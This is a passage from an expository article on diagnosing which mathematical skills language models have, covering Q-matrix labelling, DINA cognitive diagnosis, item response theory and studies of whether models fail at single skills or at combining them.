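$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}} .$$

This is an accuracy that weights each item by how strongly it activates the feature. Suppose a feature has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three items, and the model fails only the first. The feature's score is then 0.4, although the model solved two of the three items. The activations serve as the Q-matrix, with graded values instead of 0s and 1s, and nobody has to decide on the skills in advance.

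However, the activations come from the text of the question, not the model's solution. A feature for derivatives may be active because the question mentions a derivative, whether or not the model can calculate one. Bohacek and colleagues therefore measure competence only by the benchmark score. They also warn that a feature can get a low score just because it is active on the hardest items. One of the lowest-scoring features for Llama 3.1 8B was "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". We can't conclude that the model is bad at adding, because plus signs also occur in hard problems that it fails for other reasons.

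Suppose a model fails the stone problem, and we apply both methods to its answers on MATH. EvalTree would count the failure against one chain of branches, perhaps quadratic equations and then algebra. The activation method would spread it over every feature active in the question, which could include features for heights or for throwing things.

The two methods' published findings are also of different kinds. EvalTree found that GPT-4o mini is weak at trigonometry, and a teacher could set exercises on that. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bohacek and colleagues list "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation" among the worst features, which describes a type of text more than an ability. We can't use either finding to check the other, because they concern different models and the Llama score averages over ten benchmarks. The activation method also produces far more output. It identified over 8,000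 gaps for Llama, and the researchers sometimes used another language model to filter and group the results.

### How well do labels survive checking?

A row of a Q-matrix can include a skill the item doesn't need or omit one it does need. Most checks test only for unnecessary skills.

For SkillEval, three annotators with engineering degrees judged whether answering a question required a given skill. They judged 780 skill-question pairs, with up to ten questions for each of the 100 skills, and accepted 652 pairs (83.6%) by majority vote. They agreed fairly well on what "required" means, with a kappa of about 0.71.

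An error rate of 16.4% can distort a skill score. Suppose a model solves 50% of the items that need fractions and 90% of all others. If 16.4% of the items labelled "fractions" don't need them, the model's fractions score will be about 57% instead of 50%. Unnecessary labels mix unrelated items into a skill's score, so they tend to make a model's strengths and weaknesses look smaller than they are.

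The annotators judged only the skills the procedure had already assigned, so they could not find missing ones, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge. If "Vieta's formulas" were the only label on the stone problem, most annotators would probably accept it. But a model that made a mistake with the fractions would get a lower score for Vieta's formulas. The check of the skill-slices had the same limitation.

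To check their labels, Cui and colleagues examined 400 of the labelled problems by hand and confirmed the labels of 317 (79%). They also tested GPT-4.1 mini on 325 example problems that the New York standards attach to particular concepts. It chose the intended concept for 192 (59%), a different one for 74 and none for 59.

The second check is stricter, because a label can seem reasonable to a reader without being the concept intended in the curriculum. This check may be too strict, since some of the 74 problems might fit the chosen concept equally well. However, the 59 unlabelled problems are clear omissions, which a check of existing labels would never find.

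Cui and colleagues also give examples of imperfect labels. One problem asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road if they stand 4 metres apart with none at either end. Its label is about measuring a length by laying shorter objects end to end. That is relevant, since the road has six 4-metre intervals, but it leaves out the step that a solver is most likely to get wrong. The solver must realise that there is one fewer tree than there are intervals, which makes the answer five.

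Labels also depend on whether the labelling model is given a solution. Arda and colleagues labelled 2,470 items from MATH and the science benchmark GPQA with and without a reference solution. They measured the overlap between two sets of labels by dividing the number of words the sets share by the total number of distinct words in them. For example, "solving quadratic equations" and "factoring quadratic equations" have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap was 0.73 between two runs without the solution, but 0.37 when only one of the runs included it.

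Some of this difference may come from wording, because a solution introduces new vocabulary and the measure treats synonyms as different. Merging the phrases into 100 clusters would remove some of the differences. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o mini often names different skills after seeing a solution.

It isn't clear which labels are better. Another language model compared the labels made with and without the solution for 600 items, in both orders to rule out a preference for whichever came first. It chose the same set in both orders for 357 items, and these choices were split almost evenly between the two sets. On MATH it preferred the labels made without the solution 59% of the time, and on GPQA it preferred those made with the solution 61% of the time. The nearly even split overall doesn't show whether the labels are any good, since both sets could be equally bad.

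### What if the model solves the problem another way?

Many problems can be solved in several ways, so a label may describe the textbook's method and not the model's. Cui and colleagues consider the label on the following problem accurate. Two towns are 350 km apart. A car leaves the first at 8:00 at 40 km/h, and two hours later another leaves the second at 50 km/h to meet it. When do they meet? The label includes representing the problem by an equation with a letter for the unknown, but a solver can find the answer with arithmetic alone. At 10:00 the first car has gone 80 km, so the cars are 270 km apart and approaching each other at 90 km/h. They meet three hours later, at 13:00.

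A model that solves the problem this way gets credit for a skill it didn't use. If it makes a mistake in the arithmetic, the evaluation will count the error against its ability to write equations. None of the label checks above compared the labels with the tested models' solutions, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. If almost all models use the standard method, the effect on their scores will be small.

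Researchers could instead label each model's own written solution. These labels would describe the model's method better, provided the written steps reflect how it got the answer. But each model would then have its own Q-matrix, and two models' scores for the same skill would come from different items. A model could also use methods that don't need a skill it lacks, and the evaluation would never reveal the weakness.

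Another solution is to record alternatives, for example that the stone problem needs either Vieta's formulas or the quadratic formula. An ordinary Q-matrix can't express this, because two 1s in an item's row don't show whether it needs both skills or only one. Arda and colleagues found items that seem to be of each kind. One item, about a series of book trades, required keeping track of both events and objects. According to the statistical model's estimates, models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, and models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had.

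The other item had labels for obeying a word count and for adapting dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill solved it 97% of the time, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, and those with neither 12%. Arda and colleagues say that either skill is enough, which overstates the result for the Urdu skill. But the item clearly doesn't require both skills, even though its row looks just like the row for the item about books.

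Writers of new items can sometimes make alternative methods impractical. For example, the sum of the squares of the roots of *x*⁵ − 3*x*⁴ + *x* − 7 = 0 is 9, which follows quickly from Vieta's formulas. No general formula gives the roots of such an equation, so a solver who doesn't know Vieta's would probably have to approximate all five numerically. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence that the solver knows Vieta's formulas than it would be for a quadratic. This approach only helps with new benchmarks.

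### Are these skills or just narrower topics?

Quadratics, inequalities and logarithms can each still mix several skills, so splitting algebra into these narrower topics may not answer the critics of topic scores.

In the list by Didolkar and colleagues, nearly all the entries for MATH name mathematical content, such as "matrix operations" or "base conversion". None is about turning a story into an equation, choosing a strategy or checking a result. Six of the eleven entries under probability all mean that the solver has to count arrangements or combinations.

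The list is also arranged by MATH's subjects, so content that is used in several subjects has separate entries in each:

| Content | Subjects in which it has an entry |
|---|---|
| Ratio and proportion | Prealgebra, algebra, geometry |
| Complex numbers | Algebra, intermediate algebra, precalculus |
| Sequences and series | Algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, precalculus |
| Prime numbers | Prealgebra, intermediate algebra, number theory |

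Merging these entries would be easy and give scores that cross subject boundaries. Giving each item only one label is a more serious limitation. The stone problem would probably go under "quadratic equation skills", and a wrong answer would lower that score whether the model made its mistake in the equation, the theorem or the fractions.

The two MATH capabilities in Zeng and colleagues' main example also resemble two of the benchmark's existing subjects, Counting & Probability and Geometry, so topic scores might well have shown a similar gap.

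SkillEval's labels cross subject boundaries more often. Its "Quadratic Formula" cluster has 451 items, mostly from MATH but including about 20 science questions that need algebra. Arda and colleagues give two of the MATH problems as examples, but neither needs the quadratic formula. One asks for which *x* the expression √(√(*x*² − 16) − 3) is defined. The inner root must be at least 3, so *x*² must be at least 25. The other asks for the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* when *a* is between −6 and −2 and *b* is between 3 and 5. Rewriting it as 1 + *b*/*a* gives the answer, 1/2. The annotators saw revised skill names, which may fit better, but this cluster looks more like a broad area of algebra than a skill.

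The overlap with existing categories also appears in the results. After Arda and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, their skill estimates had almost no remaining correlation with accuracy on new items.

Narrower topics can still be useful, as phi-2's uneven results on fractions in MathCAMPS showed. The experiment with worked examples also suggests that narrower labels group problems better than subjects do. These labels make topic scores more detailed, but they don't separate the skills that a single problem requires.

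Labels for processes, such as setting up equations or checking results, would be closer to what the critics want, but the way researchers build these lists can exclude them. The SkillEval prompt, for example, rules out any label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark's items. This excludes skills too common to score separately, but it also favours narrow pieces of content over processes used throughout mathematics.

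## How can skills be inferred from right and wrong answers?

Once items have skill labels, the simplest skill score is a model's accuracy on all the items with a given label. The formula is the one for a topic score, except that the Q-matrix entry $q_{ik}$ determines whether item $i$ counts towards skill $k$:

$$A_k = \frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i q_{ik}} .$$

MathCAMPS, EvalTree and the skill-slices study score skills this way. The method works if each item needs only one skill, but if items need several, a weakness in one skill also lowers the scores for the others.

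Model X from the second section succeeds 95% of the time at skill A and 50% of the time at skill B. Suppose a test has 10 items that need only A, 40 that need only B and 50 that need both. X should solve about 9.5, 20 and 23.75 of them, respectively. Its score is then 33.25 out of 60 (55%) on the items that need A and 43.75 out of 90 (49%) on the items that need B. These scores differ by only 7 points, compared with a true gap of 45, and make X look mediocre at both skills.

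A cognitive diagnosis model uses all the items to estimate which combinations of skills best explain a language model's answers taken together. Counting only the items that need a single skill would give the right values here, but it would discard half the test and leave only ten items for A.

### How the DINA model works

DINA is a popular cognitive diagnosis model and the basis of several more general ones. The name stands for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate", after the electronic component that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A language model either has a skill or lacks it, so mastery of skill $k$ is a number $\alpha_k$ that is 1 or 0. Every item is conjunctive. For item $j$, the product

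$$\eta_j = \prod_k \alpha_k^{\,q_{jk}}$$

is 1 if the model has every skill the item needs and 0 if it lacks at least one. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } \eta_j = 1,\\ g_j & \text{if } \eta_j = 0. \end{cases}$$

$c_j$ is usually below 1 because a model with all the skills can still make a mistake, and $g_j$ is usually above 0 because a model without them may guess or find another method. A model that lacks one of three necessary skills has the same chance of answering correctly as a model that lacks all three, and extra skills don't compensate.

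Suppose an item needs skills A and B, with *c* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.2. We know nothing about the model yet, so we give each of the four possible profiles a probability of 0.25. The model then gets the item wrong. A model with both skills would get it wrong 10% of the time, and any other model 80% of the time. We multiply each profile's probability by the chance that a model with that profile would get the item wrong, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The second column of numbers below shows the new probabilities.

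| Profile | At first | After a wrong answer on an item needing A and B | After a correct answer on an item needing only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Only A | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Only B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Both skills | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total probability of having A | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Total probability of having B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The wrong answer lowers the probability of each skill from 0.50 to 0.36, but we can't tell which one is missing. Next, the model solves an item that needs only A and has the same *c* and *g*. This raises the probability of A to 0.72. A model that has A probably failed the earlier item because it lacks B, so the probability of B falls to 0.22, even though the new item doesn't involve B.

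If the model had solved the first item, the probability of each skill would have risen to 0.73, a larger change than the wrong answer caused. The change is larger because solving a conjunctive item is evidence for all the skills it requires, while a failure has several possible causes.

The result also depends on labelling each item with the right skills. In *From Scores to Skills*, a study of 30 language models on accounting questions, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that methods such as DINA rely heavily on an accurate Q-matrix. Suppose someone had overlooked B and labelled the first item with A alone. The wrong answer would then have cut the probability of A to 0.11, and the correct answer would have raised it to only 0.36 instead of 0.72, so we would conclude that the model probably lacks A when it probably has it.

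Nobody knows *c* and *g* in advance, so researchers estimate them from the answers of many models. But to estimate *c* for an item, they need to know which models have the skills it requires. Programs therefore start with a guess about which models have which skills, use it to estimate *c* and *g*, revise the guess, and repeat until the values settle. As a result, a model's skill profile depends partly on which other models were tested.

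### Why some items should need only one skill

In the table, "neither skill" and "only B" have the same probability at every stage, and they would still be equal after a thousand more items of these two kinds. Every such item requires A, so a model without A lacks a necessary skill whether or not it has B. Only an item that requires B alone can distinguish the two profiles.

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly when the answers determine *c* and *g* for every item and the share of test-takers with each profile. The Q-matrix has to meet three conditions:

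- Each skill has at least one item that needs that skill and no other.
- At least three items need each skill.
- After we set aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

A ten-item test with one item for A, one for B and eight for both breaks the last condition. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on such a test and found two sets of estimates that fitted the answers equally well. For the item on A, *g* was about 0.20, the true value, in one set and 0.32 in the other. More test-takers would not have helped, because the problem was the test's design.

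These conditions assume that the Q-matrix is already known. Learning it from the same answers is harder. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that the answers can't determine both the Q-matrix and the other values if any skill is needed by only one item.

Test writers can include the items needed to infer skills, but anyone analysing an existing benchmark is limited to the items already in it. Competition problems often combine several skills.

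### Skill profiles for 2,765 models

In March 2026, Liu, Xu and Gu, three statisticians at Columbia University, applied DINA to the level-5 problems in MATH (*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*). They started with the answers of 4,491 models to 1,324 problems, taken from a public leaderboard. They removed every problem that fewer than 5% of the models solved and every model that solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems.

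To get a first Q-matrix, the researchers converted each problem and its solution into an embedding, then used a clustering program to sort the problems into 28 groups of at least ten. Gemini 3 Pro named the groups, and the researchers checked the names against common keywords. At this stage, each problem was assigned one skill, which was its group.

The researchers then learned the Q-matrix and the models' mastery together. Their program treated each entry of the first Q-matrix as 90% likely to be right and repeated three steps:

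1. For each model and skill, it compares how well the model's answers fit if the model has the skill and if it doesn't. It then sets mastery to 1 or 0 at random, with the better-fitting value more likely.
2. It does the same for each entry of the Q-matrix, also taking the 90% into account.
3. For each problem, it updates *c* to the share of correct answers among the models that have all the necessary skills, and *g* to the share among the rest.

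This avoids working through all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible profiles. It also gives the answers much more weight than the original groups. A 90% probability means odds of 9 to 1. At the study's average values of *c* and *g*, a correct answer is about 3.5 times as likely from a model with the necessary skills as from one without them, so the answers of two models can outweigh those odds.

Some of the resulting changes make sense. One problem in the group "Range of Functions" asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The program added "Solve Equations", which the published solution requires. Other changes are harder to defend. The program added "Word Problem with Percentage" to a problem about the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. It also added "Game Theory with Integers" to at least three problems, including one that asks for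 the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700. Liu and colleagues call the label on that problem noise, but they explain the other two "Game Theory" labels as signs of strategic reasoning. Such flexible explanations could make almost any label seem justified.

Right and wrong answers can show that certain models tend to fail the same problems, but they can't be used to name what those problems have in common. Each skill keeps the name of its original group, however many problems the program later adds or removes. Some names were doubtful from the start. For example, the "Triangle Inequality" group includes a problem about a rope wound around a pole and another about the areas between concentric circles, and neither depends on that inequality.

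The fitted model gives a probability that each language model has each skill. Liu and colleagues averaged these probabilities by model family:

| Family | Average probability of mastery |
|---|---|
| Qwen | About 0.55 to 0.75 on nearly all skills |
| DeepSeek | Uneven: 0.58 for common divisors or multiples, 0.25 for complex numbers and roots, 0.20 for vector operations |
| Gemma, Llama, Phi, Yi, Mistral, Mixtral | Mostly between 0.25 and 0.45 |

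Newer generations usually did better, but Llama 2 outperformed Llama 3. Its accuracy was also higher, at 28.5%, compared with 12% to 16% for the three later versions. This is surprising because Llama 3 is generally the stronger model. The 5% cut-off may explain the result, since it could have removed most of the Llama 2 variants and kept a few unusually good ones. If so, the averages describe only the remaining variants, not the whole families.

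The averages across all the models are also puzzling. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively good at structured algebraic manipulation, yet "Solve Equations" averages only 0.39, among the lowest of the 28 skills, while "Recursive Properties" averages 0.47. It seems likely that the "Solve Equations" column measures something other than skill at solving equations.

### How much do these profiles prove?

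The average value of *c* in the study is 0.53, so a model that supposedly has every necessary skill still fails almost half the time. The average *g* is 0.15. With these values in the earlier example, the first wrong answer would lower the probability of each skill from 0.50 to about 0.44, rather than to 0.36. After the correct answer on the item for A, the probability of B would be 0.39 rather than 0.22.

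The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether 0.53 is the chance of a correct answer or of a slip. Liu and colleagues define *c* as the chance of a correct answer, but they call the estimates "slipping parameters" and report higher values for problems that fewer models solve. If 0.53 is the chance of a slip, *c* is 0.47 and the wrong answer in the example would lower each skill to 0.45. Either way, a single answer is weak evidence about any one skill.

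Weak evidence can add up over hundreds of problems. Liu and colleagues tested their program on simulated answers, for which they knew the true profiles. One set of simulations used 30 skills and 1,000 items, with *c* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.3, so the gap between *c* and *g* was about the same as in the real data. The program classified about 98% of the individual skills correctly. It got the whole profile right for only 51% to 61% of the simulated models, because that required classifying all 30 skills correctly.

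The simulated answers followed the rules of DINA exactly, but real models' answers may not. The paper also cites a proof that such estimates become accurate as the data grow, but the proof assumes that every possible profile occurs among the models tested. That is impossible with 268 million profiles and only 2,765 models, so the proof provides little reassurance here.

The models' average mastery has a rank correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, which Liu and colleagues take as support for their estimates. A low correlation would have been a bad sign, but averaging across skills removes the differences between them, which are the reason for using DINA. A method that gave each model a single mastery score for all skills could achieve the same correlation.

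The study is also poor evidence that skills cut across topics. The clustering program heavily penalized any group that mixed MATH's seven subjects, and each of the 28 final groups contained problems from only one subject. DeepSeek's weakness in vector operations might therefore also show up in its precalculus score. Only the later changes to the Q-matrix could connect different subjects, and those changes include the noise.

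### Ability without named skills

*Item response theory* is an older method from educational testing that needs no Q-matrix. In its common two-parameter form, each model $i$ has a single ability $\theta_i$, and each item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}} .$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The item's discrimination determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0.5. Their chances of solving it are 44% and 56% if its discrimination is 0.5, but 18% and 82% if its discrimination is 3. Solving an item with high discrimination is much better evidence of ability, so two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates.

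The formula also explains why a benchmark can measure some models' ability more precisely than others'. If a model's chance of answering an item correctly is $p$, the information the item provides about the model's ability is $a_j^2\,p(1-p)$. This is greatest when $p$ is 50%, and about a thirteenth as much when $p$ is 98%.

Castleman, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Math Benchmarks*, applied this method to three mathematics benchmarks. They found GSM8K, a set of school word problems, too easy for the leading models of the time and MathOdyssey too hard. Their poster, *Rethinking Math Benchmarks for LLMs using IRT*, describes MATH as the best suited of the three, but the best models have come close to the maximum score on MATH since that assessment in early 2025. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied the same approach to 11 benchmarks with 41,871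 items and also found varied shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measure ability.

Castleman and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed when they used only highly discriminating questions. This could mean that the models have different strengths, but a ranking based on fewer questions is also noisier.

Item response theory with one ability can improve on the overall score, but it can't represent a skill profile. If every item has positive discrimination, the language model with the higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly. MathCAMPS found that Gemma 7B was far better than phi-2 on one fourth-grade standard and far worse on another. With only one ability, such a reversal could happen only by chance.

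Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities, which a program finds. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, used the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, including MATH. It found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The models' MATH scores had a correlation of 0.70 with general reasoning.

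The method found no separate mathematical skills, but this is weak evidence against them because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite. Ai2 notes that other benchmarks might produce other abilities. The method correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's average score on each benchmark. Those simpler predictions treat all questions in a benchmark as equally hard, so much of the improvement may come from knowing which questions are difficult. The plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen held-out questions.

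Estimates of unnamed abilities can also change each time a model is trained. Suppose two numbers describe each model's ability in algebra and geometry. We could replace them with the model's average ability and the difference between its two abilities, and the predictions would be the same. Since both descriptions fit the data equally well, a program may find a different one each time it runs. When Arda and colleagues retrained a model with hundreds of unnamed abilities, the estimates for a given ability had almost no correlation between runs. Even after they rotated the results to match as well as possible, the average correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43. For the named skills in SkillEval, a neural relative of DINA, it was 0.96. The Q-matrix keeps the meaning of each number fixed between runs, even if the matrix is incorrect.

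Named skills don't require DINA's sharp division between having a skill and lacking it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, use a Q-matrix with 35 mathematical abilities and estimate each as a level between 0 and 1. The abilities include processes, such as multi-step problem solving, as well as content. They tested 41 models on three benchmarks and compared the estimates from each. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in each benchmark, and for 14 of these, the estimates from any two benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5.

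These correlations are some evidence that the estimates carry over to new items. But a strong model will tend to have high estimates for every ability on every benchmark, and a weak model low ones, so correlations of this size could arise even if each of the 41 models were equally good at every ability. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues would have to remove each model's overall level and check whether its relative strengths and weaknesses still agree across benchmarks.

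## When a model fails a problem, is a skill missing or does it fail to combine skills?

DINA treats a wrong answer as a sign that the solver lacks at least one skill the item needs. But a model can have all the skills it needs and still fail because it can't use them together, doesn't notice that one of them applies, or makes a slip. Researchers can't identify the cause from final answers alone, so several groups have tested models on the parts of a problem as well as the whole.

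### Four causes of the same wrong answer

The stone problem from the first section requires an equation, Vieta's formulas and work with fractions. A model could fail it for four different reasons, and each needs a different follow-up test.

| Cause | What happens on the stone problem | What a further test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | The model doesn't know Vieta's formulas. | It also fails when asked only for the sum of a quadratic's roots. |
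| Failure to combine skills | The model sets up the right equation, then applies Vieta's formulas to the height formula instead and gets 16. | It passes each step alone but keeps failing the whole problem. |
| Not seeing that a skill applies | The model knows Vieta's formulas but looks for the two times by trial and error. | It succeeds after a hint to use the formulas. |
| Slip | The model gets 16 − 24/5 wrong this time. | It solves the problem on most other attempts. |

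A skill profile has no entry for the last three causes. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items that need only skill A, 90% of those that need only skill B, and 40% of those that need both. If DINA classifies the model as having both skills, all its failures on the combined items have to count as slips. Classifying the model as lacking either skill contradicts its results on the single-skill items. If the benchmark had no single-skill items, this contradiction wouldn't show up, and the model would seem to lack A or B.

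Adding a column for "combining skills" to the Q-matrix wouldn't help much. Most competition problems probably need two or more skills, so the new estimate would closely follow the overall score.

### The product rule

The product rule gave the expected success rates of models X, Y and Z on problems that needed both skills. It multiplies a model's success rates at the two skills, assuming that its lapses in them are unrelated. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each skill should therefore solve 81% of such problems. If it solves only 60%, something about combining the skills is probably causing extra errors. A shortfall of a few points is weak evidence of this, because the standard error with 100 problems is about four points.

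Lapses in two skills are often related, but this matters less when the model is good at both. If a model has a 90% success rate on each skill and applies them as well together as alone, its success rate on the combination must lie between 80%, if the lapses never coincide, and 90%, if they always do. A rate of 60% would mean that at least one skill works less well in the combination than alone. With 60% on each skill, the range is 20% to 60%, so we can infer very little about mediocre models this way.

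A more serious problem is that combined problems may require harder versions of a skill than the separate tests do. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary fraction questions right, but only 75% of the awkward ones that come up in word problems. If it also sets up 90% of the equations correctly, it will solve 67.5% of the combined problems. That is 13.5 points below the 81% predicted by multiplying the two 90% scores, even though combining the skills caused no errors.

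Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, found a pattern that seems to fit the product rule. They paired skills extracted from MATH, one from prealgebra or algebra and one from another subject. Language models wrote questions that required both skills, and graduate students checked and often revised them. One of the 210 questions asks for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. The number is even, not divisible by 3, and divisible by 23 + 17 = 40, so the answer is 2 + 5 = 7.

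For many models, the score on these questions was close to the square of the score on MATH:

| Model | MATH score | Square of MATH score | Score on paired skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
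| MetaMath-13B | 18.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Shah and colleagues suggest that a model's MATH score reflects its average success at one skill, so its score on questions that need two skills should be the square of its MATH score. If so, most of the models had no special difficulty combining skills. The small DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, scored about three standard errors above the square of its MATH score.

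However, many MATH problems already need several skills, so the square relation means that a paired question is about as hard as solving two MATH problems in a row. The students also favoured questions that language models had got wrong, and they changed 130 of the 210, sometimes to make them harder. Their choices therefore partly determined the difficulty, and the close fit may be a coincidence. A proper test would measure each model's success at the two skills in each pair.

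### Chained school problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, measured accuracy on the individual problems as well as on their combinations. They joined 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many of 27 unicorns are female and live in Scotland, and the answer is 6. In the second, Peter's locker has a volume of that many cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

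The researchers tested each model on the first problems alone, on the second problems with the number filled in, and on the chains. They then subtracted the product of the first two scores from the chain score. The second problems used the same numbers as in the chains, so unequal difficulty is a much smaller concern here.

Most models scored below the product. In four model families, the gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper model as for the more expensive one, even though the two models' GSM8K scores were often similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored over 80% on MATH but under 60% on the chained school problems.

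Some models made more mistakes on the first problem just because a second one followed it in the prompt. Others solved the first problem but then failed the second more often than when it was given alone. When the second problem didn't depend on the first, putting both in the same prompt lowered accuracy on the second only slightly. This is good evidence that the extra text alone didn't cause the errors on the second problem, and that part of the difficulty was using an earlier result.

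Hosseini and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. Between 100 and 400 training steps, its GSM8K score kept rising while its score on the chains fell. Someone who saw only the GSM8K score would have thought the model was still improving at school mathematics.

### Training two skills separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that each required only one of two skills. They then tested the model on problems that combined both.

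The training often worked well for the individual skills. For example, accuracy on geometry problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by only about 6 points or not at all. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced the skills in a pair with related ones.

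One pair that didn't improve shows why these results are hard to interpret. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of polynomials. The example combined problem is to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. But *x*² + 1 has no real roots, and the two polynomials have no real root in common, so a solver who used only the two practised skills could easily conclude that they have no common factor. The problem requires another skill, such as factoring by grouping or carrying out Euclid's algorithm on polynomials.

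Sun and colleagues chose combined problems that a solver can't answer by applying the two skills one after the other, so the product rule doesn't apply to them. The experiment shows that training on separate skills may not transfer to harder problems that combine them, but the model could be failing because it lacks a third skill.

### Supplying the first steps

In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) take problems a model has failed and give the model more and more of the solution. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, breaks each problem into steps and solves each step. It then rewrites the problem with the first step solved, then the first two, and so on until only the last step remains.

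In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One version of the problem adds that she uses 7 eggs, and the next also adds that 9 are left. Suppose a model fails until it is told that 9 eggs are left, and then correctly answers that she makes $18. An and colleagues conclude that the model can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication. But a model that couldn't subtract at all would behave the same way. The hints show where the model fails, but only a separate test of that step can show whether the skill is missing.

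The study tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families. It included a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B could solve every rewritten version of it.

| Benchmark | Content | Problems kept | Average number of steps | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic | Dates and times | 1,448 of 1,850 | 4.6 | 18–46% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,176 of 1,319 | 3.9 | 78–94% |
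| Math-Hard | The hardest MATH problems | 773 of 1,324 | 5.5 | 25–46% |

Translating the problem into algebra was the most common sticking point on Math-Hard, accounting for 41 to 63 failures per model. Several of MATH's subjects require this skill, so it would not have been identifiable from topic scores. When the researchers repeated the ToT Arithmetic analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 in place of GPT-OSS-120B, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same.

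Models with similar scores sometimes needed different amounts of help. Qwen 3B and Granite 8B both scored about 32% on ToT Arithmetic. On 65 problems about finding meeting times in two people's schedules, Qwen failed 15 even when the prompt supplied every step but the last, while Granite failed five. However, the last step in these problems was to write the answer in JSON, a structured text format. The prompt should already have contained the number, so these failures are poor evidence about scheduling or combining skills.

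The researchers also tested the steps separately, with puzzling results. On GSM8K, Qwen 3B averaged 74% across the separate skills and Granite 2B averaged 62%. With about four steps per problem, the product rule predicts overall scores of roughly 30% and 15%, but the models scored 80% and 83%. All six models scored between 11% and 29% on extracting numbers from text, which nearly every word problem requires.

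An and colleagues argue that testing skills separately overestimates how well models use them together, but in their GSM8K results, separate tests appear to underestimate it. This is probably because many steps are ambiguous or unanswerable outside their original problem. Without reliable scores for the steps, we can't tell from the study whether a model lacks a skill or fails to combine skills.

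### Supplying a plan

The rewritten problems in STaD reveal both the steps and their answers. To test the effect of the steps alone, the researchers took date problems that a model had solved with help and replaced each supplied answer with a placeholder. The three models tested then solved only 8% to 14% of these problems. Knowing the steps was rarely enough, though the unexplained placeholders may have confused the models.

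Wang, Ma and colleagues separate these kinds of help more cleanly in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026). GPT-5.4 writes a list of intermediate goals for each problem. The tested model gets eight attempts at each goal alone. It also gets eight attempts at the whole problem without help, eight with the list of goals, and eight with the list and the answers to the goals.

One experiment used 38 AIME problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in an earlier round. It solved two without help and 17 when given a list of goals for each problem. With a list from a different problem, or with general advice to break the problem down, it solved five. When correct answers were added to the right list, it solved 15, and when wrong answers were added, it solved 14. So the model could often carry out a plan that it hadn't found. In some of these cases the model didn't apply a skill it had, but in others the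 list may have contained an idea that the model lacked.

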